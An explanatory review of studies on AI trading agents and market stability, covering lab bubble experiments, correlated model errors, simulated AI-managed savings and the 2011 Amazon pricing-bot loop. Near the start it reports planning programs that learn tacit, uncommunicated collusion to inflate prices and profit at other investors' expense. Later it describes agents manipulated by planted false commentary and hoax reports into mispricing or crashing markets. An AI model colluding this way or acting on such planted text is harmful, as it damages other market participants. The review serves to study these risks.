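Those programs only react to past results. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026), a follow-up study by the same three researchers, describes programs that can also plan by predicting how a trade now would change the market they face later. These programs are a small group of speculators in a market that also includes arbitrageurs with limited capacity to correct prices and positive-feedback investors, who buy after the price rises and sell after it falls.

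When good news arrives, the speculators buy together and push the price above the new true value. Feedback investors see the rise and buy too. The speculators then sell to them, and the price returns to its true value. If feedback investors add 50 cents to every dollar of price increase, the loop gain is 0.5 and a purchase that would have raised the price by $1 raises it by $2. The speculators profit from this amplification, and they can do the same in reverse after bad news.

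This is harder to sustain than trading less. Once the price is far above the asset's true value, each speculator wants to sell before the others do. If the price never rises much, the group has little with which to punish a member who failed to join in. The programs learned, without communicating, a more elaborate form of price trigger that overcame both problems. The strategy appeared when feedback trading was strong, so trend followers are part of the cause.

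Neither study shows that trading firms' programs do this. Goldstein describes both as work in progress, and Dou and colleagues call the first a qualitative proof of concept. The experimental programs are much simpler than the systems a large firm would use, and they learned in a market with stable rules. The second study also provides little evidence about language models, which can plan without this kind of training but may not find the same strategy.

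### Markets where language models stay close to true value

The best evidence for stability comes from an experiment known for producing bubbles among human traders. Traders start with 100 units of cash and four shares. Each period, a share pays a dividend of 0.4 or 1.0 with equal probability, and cash earns 5% interest. At the end, the experimenter buys back every share for 14. Since the average dividend of 0.7 is 5% of 14, a share is worth 14 throughout.

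In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) ran this market with six language models and compared the results with 19 markets of human traders. Each AI market had 20 copies of a single model and lasted 30 periods. The prompt stated the buyback price and warned against paying more than 14 near the end. The models could see past prices and their own trades, and wrote notes to themselves between rounds.

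Ouyang and Sui's *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) later used a 20-period version with 14 models, again filling each market with 20 copies of one model. The table combines results from both experiments. The typical gap is the square root of the average squared difference between the price and 14.

| Traders | Experiment | Typical gap from 14 |
|---|---|---|
| People | Henning and colleagues | 20.7 |
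| Llama 3.1 70B | Ouyang and Sui | 10.7 |
| GPT-4o Mini | Ouyang and Sui | 10.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Ouyang and Sui | 7.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | Henning and colleagues | 5.1 |
| Grok-2 | Henning and colleagues | 4.2 |
| Mistral Large 24.11 | Henning and colleagues | 2.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Henning and colleagues | 1.8 |
| GPT-4o | Henning and colleagues | 0.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Henning and colleagues | 0.7 |
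| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Ouyang and Sui | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Ouyang and Sui | 0.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | Ouyang and Sui | 0.03 |

Even with the worst model, prices stayed about twice as close to true value as they did with people, and with several models they hardly strayed from it. The comparison is fairly good because Henning and colleagues gave people nearly the same instructions and the true value is known exactly. But it somewhat favors the models, because people had 20 seconds to enter their orders each round and also had to choose between lotteries in a separate task between rounds.

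*Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a 2025 Federal Reserve study by Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee, repeated a laboratory experiment on herding with language models as the traders. Each trader receives a private hint about an asset's value and can see what earlier traders did. The models relied mainly on their own hints and followed the crowd less than people do, which should make bubbles less likely. But Hansen and Lee could get the models to herd in situations where herding was the best choice by explicitly telling them to make profit-maximising decisions.

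Ouyang and Sui's findings on how the agents reach their prices are less reassuring. Across their markets, agents expected recent price rises to continue, and more so over longer horizons. An extra 10% return in the latest period raised the forecast return over the next ten periods by about 6 percentage points. Agents also tended to sell shares that had gained and keep those that had lost, as people are known to do. They acted on their forecasts much more readily than people do, however. Private investors often leave their holdings alone after changing their minds, which slows any feedback loop. An agent that places an order with every forecast removes that delay and could increase the loop gain.

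### Markets where they form bubbles

Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, used a different classic experiment and found large bubbles in some markets of language models. Six agents forecast the price of an asset for 50 periods, and earn more the closer they get. The price each period is

(average forecast of the next price + 3)/1.05.

The asset pays an average dividend of 3 and the interest rate is 5%, so the asset is worth 3/0.05 = 60. The agents know the dividend and the interest rate but not the formula, so they have to work out this value themselves. They see past prices but not each other's forecasts.

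The formula creates strong feedback, since the price rises by about 0.95 when the average forecast rises by 1. If every agent expects the last price to continue, any gap between the price and 60 shrinks by about 5% each period and takes about 14 periods to halve. If agents instead raise their forecasts above the last price by somewhat more than its latest rise, price swings grow.

Saxena and colleagues tested 15 models, with six copies of one model in each market. They counted a bubble when the price stayed above 300, five times the asset's true value, for at least three periods. By that measure, human traders produced bubbles in five of six markets in the original experiment.

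- o3-mini, o3, Qwen3-14B and OLMO3-7B-Think formed bubbles every time, and Qwen3-32B did so in 40% of runs.
- GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash priced the asset at or very near 60.
- The other seven, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o Mini, formed no bubbles but made biased forecasts.

More reasoning did not always bring prices closer to 60. Qwen3-14B formed bubbles only when its reasoning mode was on. Saxena and colleagues suggest that bubbles need agents that can project an accelerating trend but are not capable enough to settle on the true value.

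Another market combined six different models, only two of which formed bubbles on their own. It produced bubbles in about half of 50 runs that differed only in the random seed. In 12% of runs, the first 25 periods were fairly calm and the volatility came later. If the two models that price at 60 on their own had kept forecasting 60, the price could not have gone above about 655. It went well above that, so those two models must have changed their forecasts.

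In another set of markets, Saxena and colleagues put one Gemini 3 Flash or one GPT-5 Mini agent among five copies of Qwen3-14B. Both models began by forecasting a price of 60, earned less than they could have because the actual price was different, and switched to following the trend. Gemini also tried to predict what the other agents would forecast. It earned about 536 points a period, compared with about 388 for the Qwen agents in the same markets and 320 for GPT-5 Mini in the markets where it replaced Gemini. Compared with all-Qwen markets, bubbles rose and burst faster when Gemini was present and took longer to build when GPT-5 Mini was.

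An agent that prices an asset correctly among copies of itself may therefore make a bubble worse when it trades with different agents. Saxena and colleagues tested only one market in which outcomes varied this much, and all the markets with five Qwen agents formed bubbles. But one would expect this switch from any agent that a firm rewards for predicting the next price.

### Why the results differ

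The type of agent clearly matters, since Q-learners and language models responded to different information when Anand and colleagues gave them the same game. Q-learners reacted to the payoffs they happened to receive, while language models reacted to the prompt's description of average payoffs. The effects of the other differences between the experiments are harder to separate because several vary at once.

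The difference may depend on whether agents are told what the asset is worth. Henning and colleagues stated the buyback price of 14 in their prompt, whereas Saxena and colleagues left their agents to calculate the value of 60. This can't be the whole explanation. In Ouyang and Sui's market, where the value was public, GPT-4o Mini's typical gap was 10.3 on an asset worth 14, but in the forecasting market it overpriced the asset by only 26% on average.

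How agents make money may matter more. In the trading market, an agent can sell a share for 20 when it knows the buyer will eventually get 14 for it. Correcting the price is profitable, so a few well-informed agents with enough shares can keep the price down. In the forecasting market, an agent that forecasts 60 while the price is 300 earns nothing that period. Most real markets fall between the two, because shares have no guaranteed buyback price and an investor who is right about value may have to wait years for the profit.

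How AI traders behave also depends on who else is in the market. Trend followers gave Dou and colleagues' planning programs someone to sell to, and led Gemini 3 Flash to stop relying on the true value. Mixing models does not reliably keep prices near the true value. Ouyang and Sui paired models in markets with 12 agents of each. Prices in the market of DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4o Mini stayed much closer to 14 than when GPT-4o Mini traded alone, but prices for some other pairs were about as far off as those of the worse model alone. Henning and colleagues put all six of their models in one market, with four copies of each, and saw a clear bubble in one of three runs.

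Changing the prompt can change the outcome even when the model stays the same. Ouyang and Sui made bubbles smaller with instructions that discouraged particular biases, and larger with instructions that encouraged them. In the redemption game, fewer agents redeemed when the prompt described an abstract choice between two actions, with no mention of funds or shares. Telling the story in ordinary language, without equations, made little difference. Alejandro Lopez-Lira's simulated stock market, an open-source framework, gives instructions the largest role. Anand and colleagues summarise it as a market where language-model traders compete with value investors, momentum traders, market makers and contrarians. The models can play such roles themselves and generally keep to the one their prompt assigns, so much of a market's behaviour depends on which roles the operators choose.

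Prompts could therefore be a safeguard, and Ouyang and Sui propose that regulators use them as one. But operators can also remove a stabilising instruction, and may well do so if trend-following is more profitable. Project Logos, a simulation project by the Bank of England and the Bundesbank with the BIS, may show which other design choices matter.

### Do the models just remember the experiments?

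Economists have published these experiments and their solutions for decades, so a language model's training data may include them. A model that recognises the test could give the textbook answer and then behave differently in a real market. The Q-learners do not have this problem because they start with no knowledge.

Saxena and colleagues searched the agents' explanations for signs that they recognized the experiment. They also showed each model the instructions and asked which experiment they came from, what that experiment had found and how high the bubble went. Five of the 15 models showed some recognition: o3, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 Mini, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini 3 Flash sometimes referred to the price formula, which was not in its prompt. None of the five correctly stated how high the original bubbles went.

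Saxena and colleagues conclude that recall does not drive their main results. This is convincing for the bubbles, because Qwen3-14B, the model that behaved most like people, showed no sign of recognising the experiment, and no model reproduced the human results exactly. The conclusion is weaker for the stable markets, because the data cannot separate recall from ability. All three models that priced at or very near 60 were among the five that recognised something, but they may have priced that way simply because they were more capable, since dividing 3 by 0.05 to get 60 requires no memory of the experiment. o3 also recognised the experiment, yet it formed bubbles every time.

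Anand and colleagues argue that their models were not retrieving a known solution, because identical agents reached different conclusions in the middle range, even when the prompt no longer mentioned a fund. This is good evidence against retrieval in the version where theory allows two outcomes. When the agents had private estimates of θ, theory gives a single answer. The agents agreed on that answer, and some of them identified the problem as a "global game", the textbook name for it. Their close match with theory may therefore depend on the problem having a textbook solution, which investors in a real run would not have.

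Goldstein suggests that experiments with AI agents largely avoid the usual worry about whether laboratory behaviour carries over to the real world, because the agents can't tell the difference. A Q-learner can't, but it may still behave differently outside the market it was trained in, since Dou and colleagues' results change with the amount of noise in the market. Language models may be able to tell, since a third of those Saxena and colleagues tested recognised something about the experiment. A fairer test would use a market with unfamiliar rules, where the true value can't be found in a textbook or worked out with one division.

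## Simulations of markets filled with similar AI agents

The laboratory markets held at most a few dozen AI agents. A market with thousands of them could be steadier, because some agents' mistakes would cancel out others'. How much the mistakes cancel out depends on how similar they are. Researchers can measure that similarity in language models and vary it in simulations.

### The floor on diversification

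*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) splits each agent's trade into two parts. The first part corrects the price. If a share trades at $100 and the agent estimates from its information that the share is worth $120, the agent buys because of the $20 gap. The second part responds to anything else, such as a recent trend or a news story. Correlated error is whatever these second parts have in common across agents.

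Suppose the leftover part of each agent's trade has variance s², and r is its average correlation between two agents. With N agents, the variance of the sum has N terms of s², one for each agent, and N(N − 1) terms of rs², one for each ordered pair. Taking the average divides the total by N²:

[Ns² + N(N − 1)rs²]/N² = (1 − r)s²/N + rs².

As N grows, (1 − r)s²/N shrinks towards zero but rs² stays the same, so adding agents cannot bring the sum of the two terms below rs².

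Ross and colleagues estimated a variance of 0.021 for a single model and a floor of 0.010, which implies an r of about 0.48. The table applies the formula to these figures.

| Number of agents | Variance of the average error | If errors were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| 2 | 0.0155 | 0.0105 |
| 8 | 0.0114 | 0.0026 |
| 100 | 0.0101 | 0.0002 |

The typical size of an error is the square root of its variance, so adding any number of agents reduces it only from 0.145 to 0.10, less than a third. The same limit appears in the effective number of independent agents, N/[1 + (N − 1)r], which approaches 1/r as N grows. At r = 0.48, even a million agents are equivalent to only about 2.1 independent ones.

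The floor measures a common push on the price before any agent reacts to it, so the loop gain can still increase or reduce the push's effect.

### Do better models make more similar mistakes?

To estimate r, Ross and colleagues gave seven language models the same 64 trading scenarios, which varied the gap between price and value, recent price moves, volatility and analysts' views. For each of the 21 pairs of models, they correlated the part of the models' trades that the gap between price and value did not explain. Correlations were higher between more capable models, and capability explained much of the variation between pairs, whether it was measured by scores on the MMLU-Pro exam or by people's votes in blind comparisons of answers. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference.

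The 21 pairs contain less information than 21 independent observations. Each model appears in six pairs, so one unusual model affects six data points, and the usual significance tests overstate the certainty. On MMLU-Pro, two of the eight models that Ross and colleagues list score about 35% and the others score between 72% and 88%, so the trend may depend heavily on pairs that include a weak model. The finding about companies has even less support, because the list has two models from each of four companies, and any seven of them include only three pairs from the same company.

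The leftover part of a trade is also not always a mistake. If every model sensibly buys less when volatility is high, that shared caution raises r. Ross and colleagues also averaged five answers per scenario, which removes some of each model's random variation. This makes r higher than it would be for agents that trade on a single answer, but it doesn't change the floor.

A much larger study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), supports the main trend but not the finding about companies. It compared more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models agreed more on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. Models from the same company also agreed more, by about 2 percentage points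 on that leaderboard and 7 on a larger one, where a shared architecture added another 8 points.

Studies of forecasting also find high correlations:

- In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions have an average correlation of 0.77, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for people.
- Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, simulated betting markets whose traders were language models. Ten copies of one model were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters, and going from 5 copies to 40 made the market no more accurate. Ten agents from different model families would be worth about 2.2.
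- Zhang (2026), in *Unanimously Bullish*, recorded daily calls by Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large US-listed stocks. When all three made a call in a calm market, 97% of the results were unanimous "buy" calls. Their errors had a correlation of 0.96, which makes three models worth 1.03 independent ones.

Zhang's figure comes from live recommendations on real shares, so the models could not have memorised the outcomes. But it mostly reflects their shared tendency to recommend buying. Three models that always recommend buying will be right or wrong together, depending on whether the price rises or falls, even if they reason differently.

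Begin and colleagues also offer a partial explanation. Developers often train a model to prefer the answers that people rate highly. In one family of models, this training alone raised the correlation between copies' errors from 0.56 to 0.80. Their test questions concern common misconceptions, which may have inflated the correlations, but they used the same questions before and after training.

### More AI traders can make prices more accurate

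Besides making correlated errors, a population of agents may share a correct view of an asset's value. Ross and colleagues tested this by simulating a market for one asset over 100 rounds. The asset's value started at $100, jumped to $120 after a third of the rounds and dropped to $90 after two thirds. Each market mixed copies of one language model with traders who bought and sold at random. The agents saw a slightly noisy estimate of the value, and the price moved with the difference between buying and selling.

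The price stayed closer to value as AI agents replaced random traders, for all three models tested. In markets with only AI agents, the average gap between price and value was about $1.33 with Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, $1.69 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and $2.10 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The gap was smaller for models that traded more per dollar of mispricing. Gemini traded the most and Sonnet the least, although Sonnet has the highest capability scores of the three. More capable models may therefore leave larger gaps because they trade more cautiously.

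Random traders are an easy baseline to beat, since any trader who acts on a good estimate of value will do better. The test shows that language models can use such an estimate, but not that they would improve a market where people or simpler programs already use one, or where nobody receives one.

### When every agent reads the same false commentary

In another version of this market, every agent read eight pieces of commentary each round, all falsely claiming that the displayed value was 25–30% too high and telling agents to trade on the lower figure. The average gap between price and value rose with the share of AI agents, reaching five to seven times the baseline in markets with only AI agents. Every order from the agents had pushed the price towards value when the commentary was neutral, but only 68% of Gemini's orders, 54% of Haiku's and 42% of Sonnet's did so when it was false.

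Because the agents were told to use the lower figure, the experiment partly tests whether they follow instructions. When the asset was worth $120, an agent that followed the instruction would have valued it at about $94, so a market of such agents was bound to misprice it. Ross and colleagues ran each condition only three times, made no comparison with humans, and gave the agents no outside source to check. Still, the result illustrates why a larger population gives no protection when every agent reads the same text.

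*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) used milder wording. It showed three newer models a stock position and, in half the cases, one unsourced report that the company was under investigation over its accounts. The text did not tell the models what to do. DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash sold every time they saw the report, and GPT-5.6 Luna sold 77% of the time. When the models sold, they nearly always sold the whole position.

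Wang and Saxena then simulated a market in which each agent traded with the probabilities they had measured. With 200 DeepSeek agents, the false report pushed the price at least 5% below value in 92% of runs, and with 300 it did so in every run. An equal mix of the three models produced the same 92% rate with 200 agents. The market was small, with 400 agents holding only about $12 million of shares in total. A deeper market needed proportionately more agents to crash.

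They also replayed hoaxes that had moved real markets. All three models sold after reading a copy of the fake 2000 press release about the technology company Emulex. But after a tweet from the Associated Press's hacked account in 2013 and a false report of an explosion at the Pentagon in 2023, Luna held its position in 318 of 324 decisions, usually explaining that the news needed confirmation. DeepSeek and Gemini sold in at least 90% of cases. A mix of models therefore helps against a false story only if some of them don't act on it.

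Gemini's response to the 2013 tweet also shows how testing models on past hoaxes can be misleading. When the tweet named Barack Obama, as the original did, Gemini sold in only 28% of cases and often mentioned the hack. When Wang and Saxena replaced his name with "the President", it sold in 96% of cases. Gemini had apparently recognised the original as a famous hoax, and that would not help it with a new one.

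### A model of AI agents managing savings

*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026), by a single independent researcher, simulates a larger market of 20 stocks in which AI agents manage people's savings. The agents are equations rather than language models, so they cannot notice a hoax, misread a headline or invent a strategy. Where possible, the simulation uses outside data, taking stock returns from 33 years of real US share prices and the 0.48 correlation between different companies' models from Ross and colleagues.

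On each simulated day, an agent can do four things:

1. It forms a view of each stock, which combines a view common to all AI providers, one specific to its own provider, one specific to its client, and a tendency to expect recent returns to continue.
2. If the client opens a conversation, it updates the portfolio it is aiming for. Conversations are more likely after big market moves. The chance is about 10% after a flat day and 40% after a move twice the usual size.
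3. It applies any automated risk rule. Half the agents have a volatility target. If the target is 15% and measured volatility rises to 30%, the agent halves its shareholdings. Three in ten agents have a rule that halves them once the client has lost 15% from the peak.
4. It trades immediately to reach the new portfolio.

Kohli first calculated how many independent investors these agents are worth. The average correlation between two clients' views is

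r = (1 − h) × [c + (1 − c) × H].

- h is the share of a view that comes from the client's own circumstances, which Kohli sets at 0.4.
- c is the correlation between different providers' models, 0.48.
- H is the chance that two clients use the same provider. It equals the sum of the squared market shares, or 0.66 when one provider has about 80% of chatbot use.

This gives r = 0.49, so the agents' views are equivalent to those of about 2.0 independent investors (1/0.49). With the more even market shares among business customers, the number is 2.7. Even if no two clients shared a provider, it would be only 3.5.

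Since c comes from Ross and colleagues, the figure of 2.0 doesn't independently confirm their floor. It also depends heavily on h. The agents would be equivalent to about 1.5 independent investors if 20% of each view were personal, and about 6 if 80% were. The 2.2 that Begin and colleagues found across model families is a better check because it comes from separate measurements, although they measured answers to questions, not trades.

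Kohli measures how far the agents' own trading pushes down the stock index over five days. The tail loss is the fall that only 1% of periods exceed. It was 0.62% when agents managed 1% of the market, 1.41% when they managed 5%, and 2.16% when they managed 15%. Losses grow more slowly than the agents' share because Kohli assumes a square-root law of price impact, under which four times as much selling moves the price only twice as far.

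Comparing the AI agents with an older kind of automated adviser, the periodic robo-adviser, isolates the effect of constant activity. The robo-adviser uses the same views but reviews each client only once every 21 trading days, with different clients on different days. Tail losses under the AI agents were 1.47 to 1.90 times as large as under the robo-adviser, depending on the agents' share of the market. At a 5% share the ratio was 1.82, plus or minus 0.79, from three simulated economies, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

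Most of this loss comes from agents responding together to the same outside volatility, rather than from a selling spiral like those that brought down leveraged funds. Even when Kohli gave every agent a risk rule and made price impact proportional to selling, the estimated loop gain was only 0.06, which would enlarge an initial fall by about 6%. But in one test where liquidity fell much more in bad markets, one of three economies collapsed.

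### Replaying past crises

Kohli also added AI agents to seven historical crises, using the actual daily returns of the same 20 stocks. The table shows the results when agents manage 10% of the market.

| Crisis | Fall without agents | Change in the total fall, percentage points | Largest price fall caused by agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998, Long-Term Capital Management | 25.3% | +2.5 | 5.6% |
| 2000–01, dot-com crash | 26.3% | +1.1 | 3.5% |
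| 2008, financial crisis | 67.8% | −1.5 | 6.0% |
| 2011, euro crisis | 18.8% | +1.8 | 3.4% |
| 2018, volatility shocks | 23.2% | +0.9 | 3.1% |
| 2020, Covid-19 | 39.7% | +8.6 | 9.4% |
| 2022, bear market | 17.8% | −0.2 | 2.1% |

Risk rules like those the agents follow are most harmful when a crash is over quickly. The agents deepened the 2020 crash by 8.58 percentage points because volatility jumped while prices were still falling fast, and their rules made them sell into the fall. In 2008 they also caused large falls along the way, but the market took so long to reach its low that they had sold early and were buying again as volatility eased. The total fall was slightly smaller than it would have been without them.

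The 858 basis points may be too high. Funds with volatility targets already existed in 2020, so the historical returns that Kohli uses as a baseline already reflect their sales. The simulation adds more sellers of the same kind, whereas in practice AI agents might take over savings that were already managed under such rules. The model also has no investors who anticipate the forced selling and wait to buy, and the 10% share is a scenario rather than a forecast.

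### Similar models or identical rules?

Ross and colleagues call the correlation between models' actions "a central determinant of systemic risk". Nagaraj and Lee (2026) reach a similar conclusion mathematically in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. The two economists, who work in the US Federal Reserve System but write in their own names, treat a shared AI model as a risk that adding more agents cannot reduce. They conclude that regulators need to limit dependence on any single model before something goes wrong.

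In Kohli's results, tail losses did not rise when more agents shared a provider. Replacing the current providers with ten of equal size changed these losses by 0.2%, which is indistinguishable from zero. Market-wide selling came instead from automation that responds to the same events at the same time, above all the risk rules.

Like Kohli, Ross and colleagues doubt that adding providers helps, but their reason, unlike Kohli's, is that capable models from different companies already behave alike. The two papers conflict on whether making the models' views less alike would make the whole market safer. Ross and colleagues suggest slightly altering each agent's inputs as one possible way to do this. When Kohli added random variation to each agent's views, the agents traded far more, clients lost money, and tail losses rose by 12% at the highest setting.

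Much of this conflict comes from the number of assets in each market. In a market with one asset, agents that share a gloomy view can act on it only by selling that asset. In Kohli's market, an agent that dislikes one stock usually sells it to buy another, so shared views push individual prices up and down without much net selling of the market. When Kohli made agents trade more strongly on their views, the largest moves in single stocks grew from 3.9% to 4.85%, while market-wide tail losses hardly changed. Kohli's results for single stocks therefore fit the concern Ross and colleagues raise.

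In some of Kohli's tests, shared views even reduced market-wide falls because of the square-root law. Suppose agents have already bought four units of stock A and sold four of stock B, so that A is up by √4 = 2 and B is down by 2. If a risk rule then sells one unit of each, A is up by √3 = 1.73 and B is down by √5 = 2.24, so the average price has fallen by about 0.25. Without the earlier trades, the same two sales would have lowered the average by 1. When Kohli replaced the square-root law with proportional impact, this apparent benefit was no longer distinguishable from zero, but concentration still didn't increase tail losses.

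Each study's design also limits which causes it could find. Ross and colleagues' agents had no risk rules, so they could not test whether such rules matter more than similar views. In an appendix, however, they attribute most of the behaviour that different models shared in the simulated market to the agents' identical starting portfolios, which made them run out of cash or shares at about the same time. This resembles Kohli's mechanism more than a shared way of thinking. Kohli's agents all respond to a falling price by the same equations, whichever provider they use. Providers differ only in their views of stocks, so switching providers could not have made an agent react less strongly to a crash.

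Real models differ in how they react to price moves. Without a headline, GPT-5.6 Luna never traded on price moves in Wang and Saxena's tests, while DeepSeek sold a losing position in 89% of cases after a 6% fall. In their simulation of a 9.2% crash with an outside cause, 400 Luna agents left the fall at 9.2%, 400 Gemini agents deepened it to 10.8%, and 400 DeepSeek agents deepened it to 17.3%. A mix of all three models produced a 12.8% fall, close to the average of the separate results. The choice of model mattered a great deal, but mixing models brought little benefit beyond replacing some of the sellers with agents less prone to sell.

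Counting the models in use may also be a poor way to tell which of them are trading. Li and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow*, simulated markets with five agents from each of three small open models, Llama, Qwen and Mistral, and changed only the wording of a news item. When an announcement of layoffs came with an explanation, Mistral's share of the orders rose from 17.5% to 57.4%, and the agents as a group switched from selling to buying. A market can therefore use three models and still depend mostly on one of them after a particular announcement. These models are far smaller than the leading ones, but the problem would affect any rule that only counted providers.

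**Shared misinformation.** Here the two studies largely agree. Kohli made agents too pessimistic about stocks for five days. When the error reached every provider, the market fell by about 1.2%, with little difference between today's concentrated market and one with ten equal providers. When it affected a single provider, the fall depended on that provider's size:

- about 1.05% for a provider with 80% of the agents
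- 0.67% for one with 40%
- 0.19% for one of ten equal providers

Concentration therefore matters when one company's model fails or someone tampers with it, and for this kind of failure Kohli's results support Nagaraj and Lee. Having ten providers makes each failure smaller, but there are also more companies where one could happen. More providers don't help when every model receives the same false story and treats it as true.

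The two sides disagree most about an ordinary crash, without false news or a faulty model. Kohli's argument that risk rules matter is the stronger one here, because such rules have forced sales in past crashes and have the same effect whichever model chooses the investments. The claim that changing models cannot help is weaker, because Kohli's equations leave out the differences that Wang and Saxena measured. A test could settle the matter by giving several current models savings to manage in a market with many assets, and varying the models and the risk rules separately. There is no evidence from real trading either. According to *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), none of the studies it surveyed applied market-wide measures of herding to live trading by AI agents.

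### Changing the rules instead of the models

Kohli tested several remedies on simulated economies that were otherwise identical, with agents managing 5% of the market.

| Change | Effect on tail losses |
|---|---|
| Spread each trade over 5 days | −24% |
| Spread each trade over 10 days | −36% |
| Vary the settings of the risk rules | −52% |
| Limit agents' daily trading when it becomes heavy | −35% |
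| Varied settings, 5-day trades and the limit together | −63% |
| Ten equal AI providers | no clear effect |
| More personal advice | +6% |

The participation limit takes effect when agents' combined trades in a stock would exceed 20% of its normal daily volume, and then holds them to 10%. It was active on 15% of days when used alone, but on only 0.7% when combined with the other two changes, because the agents were already selling at different times. The three changes together had no measurable cost for clients, and they cut tail losses by 59–70% under 14 alternative sets of assumptions. In the replay of 2020, they reduced the extra fall from 858 to 252 basis points, though the margin of error is about as large as the remaining 252.

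Whether varied settings or slower trading works better depends on the rule. For volatility targets, varied settings cut tail losses by 65%, while slower trading cut them by only 19%. These rules respond mostly to volatility from outside, which slower selling doesn't change, but agents with different targets start selling at different points. For rules that sell after a loss, slower trading cut tail losses by 34%, while varied settings had no clear effect. Clients with different portfolios already reach the 15% loss at different times, and the main problem is the size of each sale.

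This result also qualifies the conclusion, from the theory of shared risk limits, that banks with different limits all sell when volatility rises. The banks in that theory are always at their limits, but Kohli's agents are often below theirs, so changing the limit changes when it starts to bind. Kohli also varied how far back each agent looked when measuring volatility, which is a more promising kind of difference than different limits, according to the theory.

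How a loss limit works can matter more than where it is set. In Wang and Saxena's market, a stop-loss that sold an agent's position after a 3% loss made the price fall by more than half in 400 of 450 shocks, as sales triggered further sales. A limit that instead stopped the agent from trading at the same 3% loss, without selling its shares, kept the agents from deepening the 9.2% crash at all. Spreading out the agents' decisions also reduced crashes. After the false report, 400 DeepSeek agents crashed the market every time when each decided once every four minutes. When their intervals ranged from one to ten minutes, the market crashed in 13% of runs. With 600 agents, however, it still crashed in 97% of runs, so varying the timing raised the number of agents needed for a crash but did not remove the cause.

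These simulated agents cannot anticipate a safeguard, so they never rush to sell before a participation limit takes effect, as investors may have done before China's trading halts in January 2016. An agent that must sell over five days also gets a worse price if others sell on the first day. Kohli's agents save money by selling slowly because none of them can exceed the limit. A firm whose agents could exceed it might gain by doing so in the kind of crash the limit is meant to soften. Kohli's 63% is therefore an estimate for a market in which every firm complies.

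## Field evidence: AI agents and pricing bots buying and selling

In April 2011, two booksellers' pricing programs drove the price of a biology book on Amazon above $23 million. The programs followed fixed formulas and were not AI agents, so Michael Eisen, an evolutionary biologist at UC Berkeley, could work out the whole feedback loop from public prices. He described it in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*.

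### Two pricing programs and a book about flies

A member of Eisen's laboratory wanted a spare copy of Peter Lawrence's out-of-print book *The Making of a Fly*. Amazon listed 15 used copies from $35.54 and two new ones, the cheaper at $1,730,045.91. Both new prices kept rising. Once a day, one seller, profnath, set its price to 0.9983 times the price of the other, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new price.

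Profnath's rule suits a seller that wants to be slightly cheaper than its rival. Bordeebook's rule is stranger because it always sets a higher price than profnath's. Eisen guesses that bordeebook didn't have the book. It could rely on its many good ratings to attract a buyer, then order profnath's copy and keep the difference.

Each full cycle multiplied bordeebook's price by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268. Starting from a price P, n cycles give

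P × 1.268ⁿ,

which grows without limit because 1.268 is above 1. At one cycle a day, the price doubles about every three days. Eight cycles turn $3,536,675.57, bordeebook's price on the second day Eisen watched, into the peak of $23,698,655.93. With a product below 1, the same formula would have shrunk the price towards zero. The loop gain k was about 1.27, since each rise provoked another 1.27 times as large.

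Neither formula included the cost of the book, past sales or the used copies at $35.54. A k below 1 would not have fixed that, and a price cap would have worked better. If bordeebook had added a flat $30 to profnath's price, k would have been 0.9983, but bordeebook's price would still have risen slowly over several years towards about $17,600.

On 19 April, profnath's price dropped to $106.23 and bordeebook's followed to $134.97. Eisen concluded that somebody had finally noticed. Eisen's post didn't cause the drop, since it went up on 22 April, according to Gregory (2011) in *The Genetics of Book Price Design*. Bordeebook's new price was again 1.2706 times profnath's, so its pricing rule was still in place. If profnath's rule was too, the price could have returned to its peak in 51 days. The loop could run for so long because no buyer had to agree to any of these prices.

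### AI agents on both sides of a simulated market

An AI agent can read a product description and ask questions, so it might recognise an absurd price, but it can also make mistakes that a pricing formula cannot. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Microsoft, used a simulated market to test how well AI agents shop when other AI agents are selling. The customers and businesses were invented, so the results come from a laboratory test rather than real commerce.

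The larger version had 100 customer agents and 300 business agents. A customer might want a plate of crispy flautas from a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The customer's agent searched for restaurants, exchanged messages with the restaurants' agents, received offers and paid for one. Its score was the value of the order minus the price it paid. An order that met all the customer's requirements was valued at twice the average price of the items. An order from a restaurant without live music was valued at zero, but the price was still subtracted.

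GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible total score when the search returned only the three best matches. Scores were lower with an ordinary keyword search, and longer lists lowered them further. Going from 3 results to 100 reduced the total score by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they found.

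The agents also tended to accept the first offer they received, choosing it 60–100% of the time across models and hardly ever choosing the third. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of answering first at 10 to 30 times. These rates alone don't measure harm, because taking the first of several equally good offers does the customer no harm. The larger danger is that sellers would learn to compete on speed instead of price or quality. The experiment did not test for this endogenous effect, because its agents could not learn from earlier rounds.

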